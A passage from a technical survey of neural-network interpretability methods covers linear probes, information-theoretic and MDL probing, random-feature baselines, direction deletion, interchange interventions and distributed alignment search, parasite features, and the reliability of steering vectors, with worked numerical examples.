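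Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe can do well there by memorising each word's usual tag.

### The case for the strongest probe

A year later, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy. If probing is supposed to measure how much information the representation $R$ contains about the tag $T$, the natural quantity is the mutual information,

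$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but a probe's average loss in bits is never below it. Subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English, $H(T)$ was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23, so BERT's hidden states contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A linear probe can be very misleading by this standard. If $h$ consists of two random bits and the label is their XOR, the linear probe's bound is zero, although $h$ determines the label completely.

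Pimentel and colleagues also questioned why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising words. A control task removes ambiguity by design, by giving a word such as "love" the same tag in every context.

Their own measure has an awkward consequence, though. Computing hidden states from a sentence cannot add information about its tags. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, it doesn't lose any either, so

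$$I(T; \text{sentence}) = I(T; \text{hidden states}).$$

The same holds for almost any network, trained or not. We would therefore learn something about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers need to define what it means for information to be easy to extract.

Their experiments support this. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's true mutual information with the probed property cannot be lower than fastText's, because the word can be recovered from BERT's hidden state. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. With limited data, even a strong probe partly measures how easy the information is to find. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) builds this into its definition of information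 by limiting the data available to the probe. Under this definition, processing can increase information, so a hidden state can be more informative than the sentence it came from.

### Charging for effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction as the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the hidden states. If both also have the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions take almost none. But the receiver doesn't start with the probe, and getting it there also takes bits.

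One way to account for this is to send the labels in blocks. The first block uses a code that treats all labels as equally likely. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, and retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until all the labels are sent. Take 1,000 labels with two equally common values and a first block of 100, which takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 99%, the other 900 take about 13 bits, for a total of 113. If it gives each label a probability of 50% until it has been trained on 500 labels and then reaches 99%, the total is 507. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed 500 labels to get there instead of 100.

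The other way is to transmit the probe's weights along with the labels, with a discount for weights that need little precision. The two methods gave similar results. These are the message lengths from the second one, for a probe with two hidden layers and the same tagging tasks as before:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
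| Word vectors, no context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In the first row, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but they still take more bits. The training method also removes units the probe doesn't need. When probing the first layer, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in each of the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags. Across ten sizes and types of probe, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but the message was shorter for the real tags every time.

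Message length is less impressive at distinguishing a trained network from an untrained one. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random matrices. On another tagging dataset, the message grew from 209 to 273 kilobits, or 31%. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but that drop nearly doubled the number of errors.

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that the message length depends on which weights the code assigns short codewords, so an analyst can favour one kind of probe by changing the code. They prefer to plot the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity. The area under this curve gives each representation a single score, but they advise against reporting the score without the curve. Their measures of complexity include the sum of the singular values of $W$ and how well a probe can fit shuffled labels.

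The curves show that insisting on simple probes can also produce absurd results. For part-of-speech tags, the best representation for a very simple linear probe was one that only identifies the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, such representations beat BERT at every level of probe complexity. This happens because the task is easy, since looking up each word's usual tag in the training data is already 86% accurate in English. On the harder task of finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, BERT did clearly better than fastText in every language tested except Marathi, which had by far the least training data of the five.

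*Beyond linear regression* argues that, in models of brain activity, the research goal should determine whether the map is linear or nonlinear. Applying the same principle to probes resolves much of the dispute over them. Someone worried that hidden states leak a patient's sex should use the strongest probe available, because an attacker would. A linear probe is the right choice for finding out what the next layer can pick out with a single weighted sum. Comparing how easily the same information can be extracted from two layers requires a measure that takes the effort of extraction into account.

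### Linear readouts from random networks

These proposals all treat the probe as the source of the trouble. But a linear probe can also succeed because the feature map is rich, even if nobody has trained it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt derive this from the theory of random features. Suppose a property $z$ of the input $x$ can be written as an average over infinitely many random features $\psi_\omega$, each with its own weight $\beta(\omega)$:

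$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big].$$

Draw $d$ of these features at random and average $\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$ over them. As in the proof of Barron's theorem, the squared error shrinks like $1/d$. This average is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear probe can compute it. If no feature exceeds $K$ in size and the mean square of the weights is at most $R^2$, then

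$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

features are enough to read out $k$ properties with a total squared error of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For $K = R = 1$, two properties, an error of 0.01 and a 95% chance of success, that is 4,000 features.

Almost any smooth property can therefore be read linearly from enough random features. This is consistent with Yehudai and Shamir's result that random features need exponential size to approximate some ReLU neurons, because $R$ can be very large for those neurons. The theorem does not establish whether real networks are wide enough for it to matter.

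To find out, Kutluozen and colleagues simulated a case where they knew the answer. They drew two numbers from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random waves and fed the result into a two-layer ReLU network. They measured the forward $R^2$, the share of the variance in the two original numbers that a linear probe could explain. With random weights, it was close to 1 once the network had about 100 units per layer, and a network trained to output the two numbers scored no higher.

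### Predicting the features from the factors

To separate such cases, Kutluozen and colleagues ask how much of the representation the chosen factors account for. They call a feature map $f$ a linear world model of the factors $z$ if

$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2 \|W\|_F^2.$$

Here $\tilde z$ is $z$ rescaled so that the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1, $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the features that is uncorrelated with $z$. The number $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of $\varepsilon$ relative to the variance from the factors. When $\sigma^2 = 0$, the features are exactly a linear function of the factors plus the constant $\mu$.

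The main test, reverse predictivity, runs the regression backwards. It predicts all the features from the factors and reports the share of variance explained:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}\,z(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}.$$

For example, let $z$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the features be $(z,\ 3z^2)$. The three inputs map to $(-1, 3)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$. A linear probe can recover $z$ exactly from the first feature, so the forward $R^2$ is 1. But $3z^2$ is uncorrelated with $z$ and has a variance of 2, while $z$ has a variance of 2/3. The reverse $R^2$ is therefore $\tfrac{2/3}{2/3 + 2} = 0.25$. If the features were $(z, 3z)$, both scores would be 1.

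A low reverse score may be unavoidable if the features vary in many directions. With $r$ independent factors, a linear prediction of the features stays within $r$ dimensions, so it cannot explain more variance than the first $r$ principal components do. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances of the components, this ceiling is

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

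In the example, $C_1$ is 0.75, so the factor reaches a third of what is possible.

A companion test, spectral concentration, measures how close the leading principal components are to being linear in the factors $z$. It rescales the first $r$ components to equal variance and averages the share of each component's variance that is linear in $z$. In the example this average is zero because the leading component is $3z^2$.

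In the simulation, the reverse $R^2$ of wide random networks levelled off near 0.2. Networks trained with a penalty on large weights scored 0.99 at a width of 1,024, and networks trained without it scored 0.78, although the forward $R^2$ was 1.00 for both. The penalty probably raised the reverse $R^2$ because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, so the penalty favours putting the factors in the directions that vary most. Spectral concentration separated the networks less clearly, since wide random networks reached 0.71.

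### How do trained image models score?

Kutluozen and colleagues then drew 10,000 cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, in either an underwater or a Wild West style. They tested DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, on 12 numbers giving the figures' positions. The forward $R^2$ was 0.88, which would usually count as evidence for linear features, but the reverse $R^2$ was 0.18. The same network with random weights had a forward $R^2$ of 0.33, or 0.66 after tuning the penalty on the probe's weights, and a reverse $R^2$ of 0.02. Spectral concentration was 0.26 for the trained network and 0.03 for the random one.

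So training gave the positions a much larger share of the features' variance, but DINOv3 was still far from a linear world model. Averaged over the two styles, it reached 31% of its ceiling. In the paper's appendix, raw pixels shrunk to 32 by 32 had a forward $R^2$ of 0.995 and a reverse $R^2$ of 0.17, which was 42% of their ceiling. By these measures, the positions are at least as prominent in the pixels as in DINOv3, even though no one would say the pixels contain a model of the scene.

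The third test trains a probe on one style and applies it to the other. For DINOv3, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and for the random network from 0.51 to 0.23. For the animals, the trained network kept a correlation of about 0.76 across styles, while the random network's was near zero. Correlation ignores errors of scale, which were severe. Even after the predictions were rescaled with data from the new style, a probe on DINOv3 explained only 16% of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, probes on random weights transferred almost as well as probes on trained ones (0.31 against 0.34).

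Larger versions of DINOv3 had a higher forward $R^2$ but a lower reverse $R^2$. A general-purpose model has to represent much more than the positions of six figures, so the lower reverse $R^2$ needn't be a defect. On photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, trained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling, while random ones reached 7% to 11%.

On very simple images, a random network could score higher than a trained one. For single shapes on a plain background, a random DINOv3 had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in such images, and a random network may stay close to its input. The comparison can also depend on how the analyst codes the factors. On one set of coloured 3D shapes, the random network was ahead by 0.56 when angles were coded as points on a circle, and behind by 0.07 when each angle was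 coded as its position in a list.

Kutluozen and colleagues treat a high score as necessary for a linear world model but not as proof of one. A low score rules out only a linear world model of the chosen factors, because other kinds of structure can also score low. For example, the features $(z, 3z^2)$ depend only on $z$ and represent it perfectly along a curve, yet they score 0.25. Features with little variance also score low, even if each has its own direction.

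### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Whether a successful probe proves that a representation is linear depends on what "linear" means. Under the definition from Lee and colleagues in the previous section, a feature is linearly represented if a linear readout can predict it with a small enough error. An accurate probe on new data is therefore enough to prove that a feature is linearly represented, and even a random network can represent features linearly in this sense.

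Most claims about how networks store features go further and describe the hidden state as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the feature's value. Probe accuracy isn't enough to establish this. A linear probe can read $z$ perfectly from $(z, 3z^2)$, but moving $z$ from −1 to 0 changes this vector by $(1, -3)$ and moving it from 0 to 1 changes it by $(1, 3)$, so $z$ has no single direction. Adding $(1, 0)$ twice to $(-1, 3)$ gives $(1, 3)$, which is correct for $z = 1$, but the first step gives $(0, 3)$, which no input produces.

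A feature can also be represented linearly even if a linear probe for it is inaccurate. With superposition, a hidden state can be an exact sum of feature directions while interference between them makes the linear readout inaccurate. A probe may also fail because there is too little data or because the label is poorly chosen, as happened when Othello discs were labelled black or white.

Probing the same network with random weights takes little extra work and removes some of these doubts. If a probe does much better on the trained network, training must have made the property easier to read, though the network still may not use it.

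### Refit the probe after deleting its direction

To test for use, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the hidden state and check whether the network gets worse at its task. If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

A large drop in accuracy after the deletion is supposed to show that the network needs the property, and the absence of a drop is supposed to show that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property.

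*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a new probe can usually still recover the information after the deletion. Jiang trained small transformers and recurrent networks on three tasks, including tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and fitted a new probe to the edited hidden states. In one transformer that tracked how many brackets were open, probe accuracy was 100% both before the deletion and after refitting. In 58 of 60 training runs, the refitted probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's.

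A network may store a property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If a probe reads only the first copy, deleting its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second copy. The deletion breaks the network's output if later layers use the first copy, but not if they use the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network could work without $y$.

Jiang instead deletes the probe's direction, fits a new probe, deletes that one's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing or he has deleted 100 directions. Deleting that many of a layer's 128 dimensions could damage any network, so he compares the result with deleting equally many random directions. On the odd-or-even task and on one that tracks how three objects change places, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98%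 in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random directions removed at most 4%. Representations that had seemed unused when only one direction was deleted therefore mattered a great deal.

The evidence is weaker elsewhere. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions also did harm, though in most networks removing 32 directions from the probes still did far more damage than removing 32 random ones. In two larger pretrained models, the probe usually did better than chance even after the procedure had removed 256 directions.

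Deleting a single direction can be enough to stop every linear probe from reading a property, if it is the right direction. Let $y$ be 1 or −1 in the example with two copies. The class means are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and deleting the direction $(1, 1)$ turns both into $(0, 0)$. Haufe's correction gives this same direction for the probe weights $(1, 0)$. For any property with two values, deleting the direction that connects the class means makes the means equal. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. The usual test wrongly deletes the direction of the probe's weights, which describe only one of the possible ways to read the property and can miss other features that vary with it.

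Refitting a linear probe can't detect information that remains in nonlinear form. In one of Jiang's networks on the odd-or-even task, deleting 23 directions lowered the refitted probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, but the network still solved the task as well as before.

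## Does intervening along linear directions show what a network uses?

Deleting a direction only lets an analyst check whether the network gets worse at its task. A stricter test is to run the network on one input, the base, and replace part of its hidden state with the same part from another input, the source. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is stricter because a hypothesis about how the network works predicts a specific new output after the swap.

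One example is a circuit that checks whether two comparisons agree. With letters instead of bits, the answer is "yes" if both pairs match, as in AABB, or if neither does, as in ABCD. It is "no" if only one pair matches, as in AABC. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. Let $p$ be 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let $q$ be the same for the second pair. The answer is "yes" when $p = q$.

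### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Suppose a network solves this task with a hidden state of two numbers,

$$h = (0.6p - 0.8q,\ \ 0.8p + 0.6q).$$

Each number mixes $p$ and $q$, so copying one number from the source to the base changes both variables. Atticus Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search for such cases. In one example, the base is AABC, with $p = 1$, $q = -1$ and $h = (1.4, 0.2)$, and the source is DEFF, with $p = -1$, $q = 1$ and $h = (-1.4, -0.2)$.

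1. Rotate both hidden states. The rotation $(0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2,\ -0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2)$ turns them into $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$.
2. Replace the first coordinate of the base with that of the source, which gives $(-1, -1)$.
3. Rotate the result back, which gives the hidden state $(0.2, -1.4)$.
4. Run the rest of the network from there and compare its output with the algorithm's. With $p = -1$ and $q = -1$, the algorithm answers yes.

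The correct answer to both inputs was no, so a yes after the swap is good evidence that the first rotated coordinate acts as $p$. Without the rotation, swapping the first number would give $(-1.4, 0.2)$, which corresponds to $p = -0.68$ and $q = 1.24$. If the later layers check whether $p$ and $q$ have the same sign, the network would still answer no, contrary to the prediction.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The swap above counts as one success. If the swap succeeds for 930 of 1,000 new pairs, the accuracy is 93%, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers.

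Nobody knows the right rotation in advance. The analyst chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates will represent each variable. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until swaps between training inputs produce the algorithm's answers, while the network's own weights stay frozen. Because the rotation is trained to make the hypothesis succeed, it may do so even if the hypothesis is wrong.

### A map that does the network's work

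A rotation is a linear alignment map. Causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, specifies when an algorithm counts as a correct simplified description of a network, and it doesn't require the map to be linear.

Suppose the hidden state of another network is $(p, y)$, where $y = pq$ is already the answer (1 for yes), and the later layers just copy $y$. The nonlinear map $(p, y) \mapsto (p, py)$ turns this hidden state into $(p, q)$, because $p \cdot pq = q$. For AABC, the map leaves $(1, -1)$ unchanged. Swapping in $p = -1$ gives $(-1, -1)$, and the inverse map turns that into $(-1, 1)$, so the network answers yes, as the algorithm predicts. Every swap succeeds in the same way. But the comparison of $p$ with $q$ happens inside the alignment map, not in any layer after the swap. If the analyst swaps $p$ without the nonlinear map, $y$ stays at −1 and the network answers no.

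Geiger and colleagues use a version of this circuit to show that one system can have several valid descriptions with different variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network on every swap between inputs, provided that:

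- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- every layer gives different inputs different hidden states;
- every layer has hidden states that lead to each possible output;
- the layers have enough units, in the right order, to assign one to each variable of the algorithm and leave a spare one in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the hidden state identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can compute any variable of the algorithm from the hidden state. A swap often creates a combination of values that no input produces. The map is essentially a huge lookup table, and its inverse can send each of these combinations to some hidden state from which the network gives the desired answer.

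These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different hidden states, if one ignores rounding. Some networks violate an assumption. For example, a ReLU layer can give two inputs the same hidden state, and a language model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some words first, though this seems rare in practice.

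Philosophers had already met a similar problem. According to Geiger and colleagues, early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if some mapping links the system's states to the program's, but a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear alignment maps, using networks that can be inverted exactly. They first tested the maps on the comparison task above, with lists of four numbers instead of letters and a three-layer network that solved the task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the accuracy for the algorithm with $p$ and $q$ dropped substantially in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. Whether the network appears to keep the two comparisons separate in the third layer therefore depends on the choice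 of map. The most complex map scored over 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

The second test used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers with the second name if the order is ABAB and the first name if it is ABBA.

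Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet nonlinear maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models because it assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model can pass the test because its hidden states, like random features, contain the sentence in scrambled form. The alignment map can compute the order of the names from these states and produce a hidden state that makes the model output the right name.

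The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer alignment map was nearly perfect before training began and stayed so throughout. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose at roughly the same time as the model's own.

This pattern suggests that the trained model stores the order of the names linearly. Sutter and colleagues say they find this reading intuitive but can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

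They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Analysts will miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly if they allow only linear maps, but they can confirm every hypothesis if they allow any map. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity in the map a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers disputed the same question about probes for years without settling it.

Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem only proves that a map exists. It doesn't show that training can find the map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. Training did fail for one algorithm, which begins by copying the first item in the comparison task. Every type of map stayed near 50% for that algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small.

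The maps that succeeded also worked on held-out test data, but the nonlinear map did badly when the Pythia test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. Testing on different names, topics or sentence structures can therefore help catch a map that has memorised its training data. It won't catch every misleading map, because some, such as $(p, y) \mapsto (p, py)$, are simple rules that work for all inputs.

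### The subspace illusion

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't solve the problem. A rotation can't multiply $p$ by $y$, so it can't perform the comparison in the example above, but it can still connect two directions that are unrelated in the network.

With a rotation, swapping one coordinate measures how far the two hidden states differ along some direction $v$ of length 1, and then moves the base by that amount along the same direction:

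$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, v.$$

Suppose the hidden state is $(a, b, c)$, where $a$ and $c$ both equal a feature that is either 1 or −1, and $b$ is 0 for every input. The later layers ignore $a$ and output yes if $c + 2b$ is positive, so on ordinary inputs the network relies only on $c$.

Swapping along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ nevertheless works. With the base $(-1, 0, -1)$ and the source $(1, 0, 1)$, the swap gives $(0, 1, -1)$, so $c + 2b$ becomes 1 and the answer changes from no to yes. The reverse swap changes it from yes to no. The interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, although $v$ has no component along $c$. The swap reads the feature from $a$, which has no effect on the output, and writes it into $b$, which has a strong effect but does not vary without intervention.

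Makelov and others described this kind of interpretability illusion in 2024. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Makelov's group considered such interventions unfaithful because they use directions in the network's null space, such as $a$ here. Wu and others replied that a genuine feature can also lie partly in the null space of later layers.

A small change to the example shows why the reply is persuasive. Suppose the hidden state is $(z, z)$ and the later layers use only the second number. The direction $(1, 1)$ again has a component that the later layers don't use, but the feature varies along this direction. A swap along it turns $(-1, -1)$ into $(1, 1)$, the hidden state that the source produces. In the illusion, the swap led to $(0, 1, -1)$, which no input produces. Checking whether the swapped hidden state resembles natural ones can therefore expose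 some illusions, but not those where the swap moves the base along a direction in which hidden states also vary in ordinary use.

### When a subject's gender controls the verb

*Parasite Features* examines a broader class of false findings, in which both directions may be active on ordinary inputs but have no connection in the network. In English, the verb form depends on the subject's number ("the key is", "the keys are"), not its gender. If we add a unit to a language model that records the subject's gender, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and give that unit no outgoing connections, the model's behaviour does not change.

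Let $g$ be the value of this unit and $n$ the position along a direction that controls the verb, which is singular when $n$ is negative and plural when it is positive. Suppose all the subjects in the test are singular and have $n = -0.5$. "The man" is then $(-1, -0.5)$ and "the woman" is $(1, -0.5)$. Swapping the component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ from "the woman" into "the man" adds $(1, 1)$ to "the man" and gives $(0, 0.5)$. The model now continues "the man" with a plural verb, as though it followed a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. This can happen in real models without an added unit, because they often have directions that separate inputs by gender.

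They prove that a linear map can create such a feature if two directions exist. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two classes, and a steering direction changes the output when the hidden state moves far enough along it. The two directions must not be parallel. A general linear map can also read along one direction $r$ and write along another direction $w$:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w.$$

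Let $k$ be the distance that the base moves along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. For swaps between classes, $k$ has to be large enough to push every base across the steering threshold. For swaps within a class it has to be small enough that the output stays the same. Measured from the centre of the data, these requirements are

$$\frac{m + t}{2s} < k < \frac{e}{c},$$

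where

- $s$ is how far both classes lie from zero along the discriminative direction, at least;
- $c$ is the largest difference within a class along that direction;
- $t$ is the steering threshold, on either side of zero;
- $m$ is the largest distance from zero that any hidden state reaches along the steering direction;
- $e$ is the smallest distance between a hidden state and the threshold on its own side.

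For example, suppose the classes lie on opposite sides of zero, at distances between 0.9 and 1.1, so $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$. If all hidden states are at 1 or −1 along the steering direction and the threshold is 0.5, then $m = 1$, $t = 0.5$ and $e = 0.5$. Any $k$ between 0.83 and 2.5 works. The condition does not depend on whether the network itself connects the two directions. It is easier to satisfy when the classes are tight and well separated, which is also what a linear probe needs to be accurate.

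Rotations are safer because they must read and write along the same direction. If two inputs differ only along the discriminative direction and the steering direction is perpendicular to it, $k$ can't exceed ½, though ½ was enough in the gender example. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can still create parasite features under stricter conditions.

The proof also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers when nothing is swapped. The model doesn't do this for the gender rule, since it correctly continues "the woman" with "is". When Sutter and colleagues trained maps for this rule, they therefore required that swaps between subjects of the same gender leave the output unchanged. An analyst could reject the rule by checking whether the model follows it without any intervention, so parasite features are more likely to mislead when the hypothesis fits the model's normal behaviour.

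### Parasites in pretrained models

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the hidden state, apply another invertible linear map to two of its coordinates, and swap the first. In Pythia 1B, such a map made the subject's gender control the verb's number much more reliably than a rotation did.

Two other models gave different results. In the best layer of Qwen2 1.5B, swaps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by roughly 17 with the more flexible map and by roughly 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors were about 12 and 13, so the rotation found a nonsensical feature just as well.

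Addition is a more realistic case. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, carries a 1 and gets 91. One hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that language models also compute a carry. If Llama 3.1 8B does, replacing the carry of 1 with the carry of 0 from $18 + 11$ should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts to produce this change with rotations failed, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right. The more flexible map succeeded, which could mean that the model does compute a carry but rotations can't find it.

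Further tests make this unlikely for the feature that Sutter and colleagues found. They deleted the plane it uses from the hidden state, and the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. The model makes about a third more mistakes without the plane, but it doesn't need the plane for most sums. They also trained maps in which the carry changed the answer by a different amount, such as 7 instead of 10. For every whole number from 1 to 9, these swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 7, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry to add 10.

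The deletion test doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the plane, since language models can partly compensate for missing components. It is also weak evidence about whether the model computes a carry at all. The probing experiments with repeated deletion showed that a network may store the same information along many directions, and Sutter and colleagues add that the carry could exist in nonlinear form.

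In another test, they made the topic of a review control its sentiment. Swapping from a concert review into a breakfast review, or the reverse, made the label they had assigned to the new topic about 37 times more probable relative to the other label, regardless of the adjectives. But swaps between two reviews on the same topic, which should have changed nothing, also had a sizeable effect. Interchange tests that use only pairs from different classes would not reveal this warning sign.

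### A map of the plane

Sutter and colleagues propose a geometric check for features that occupy a plane. They move the hidden states of test prompts to many points across the plane and plot how the output changes at each one. For the carry, the plot has three regions, in which the answer stays the same, goes up by 10 or goes down by 10. They then mark where the original hidden states lie on the plot.

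For the parasite features, the two classes of prompts separate clearly along one diagonal, but both lie in the region where the output stays the same. The output changes only along the other diagonal, so the difference between the classes doesn't affect it until a swap converts that difference into movement along the steering direction. Sutter and colleagues made the same plot for a feature that Pythia 1B should use, the grammatical number of the subject. In that plot, each class lies in the region that produces its own verb form, so moving from one class to the other changes the verb.

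The check gives a useful picture, but it has no clear criterion for passing. The steering direction of a parasite feature doesn't have to be perpendicular to its discriminative direction. Perpendicular directions also don't prove that a feature is false, since Garg and colleagues showed that the probe for a real feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that stores it. A subspace with more than two dimensions is also much harder to plot. Most importantly, the definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent in the network, and Sutter and colleagues define causal independence only informally. An analyst can determine from English grammar whether gender and verb number are independent, but for a carry in addition has to argue from indirect evidence such as the experiment with 7.

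Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also consider a match with a proposed algorithm necessary but insufficient. They test their own method on transformers whose algorithms they know because they wrote them into the weights by hand. These networks check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, some by sorting and others by counting. Sun and Toneva's method compares how well linear maps translate hidden states between networks, without naming an algorithm. Its similarity score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting. Similar hand-built networks could show how often alignment maps find variables that aren't there.

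### When steering vectors fail

Many researchers intervene along linear directions to control a model without proposing an algorithm for it. To make a steering vector, they collect pairs of hidden states, one from text that shows a behaviour and one from text that doesn't. They average the differences to get a vector $v$ and add a multiple of it while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

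Steering with a vector takes little compute and often works on average. But Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that the same vector can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Large values of $\alpha$ can also make the text worse, and a vector may stop working when the prompt changes. To find out why some behaviours are harder to steer, Braun compared 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat.

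Two geometric measures predicted how reliable steering would be. One is how well the differences between the paired hidden states agree in direction, and behaviours with higher agreement were easier to steer. Suppose two pairs have the differences $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their average, which is the steering vector, is $(3, 0)$, and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, the average is $(1, 0)$ and the similarity is only 0.32, so the steering vector leaves out most of what distinguishes the two texts in each pair.

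The other measure is how well the two groups of hidden states separate along the steering vector. Steering was more reliable when they separated better. A common measure of separation is the distance between the group means divided by the standard deviation within each group. If both groups are normally distributed, about 2% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint when this ratio is 4, and about 31% does when it is 1. With as much overlap as in the second case, adding a fixed multiple of the steering vector moves some inputs well into the other group and has little meaning for those that were already there.

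An analyst can compute both measures from the training data before steering. They could be a quick way to rule out unpromising behaviours, although Braun tested only one model, on multiple-choice questions. *Parasite Features* suggests that a probe's direction for one feature might happen to steer an unrelated output, and the effect would then look like proof that the model connects the two. Neither measure rules out such parasites, because gender, for example, can separate hidden states perfectly even if verb number has nothing to do with it.

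Braun also made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. A successful steering vector therefore doesn't identify a unique direction for the behaviour. This would make sense if much of each vector has no effect on later layers.

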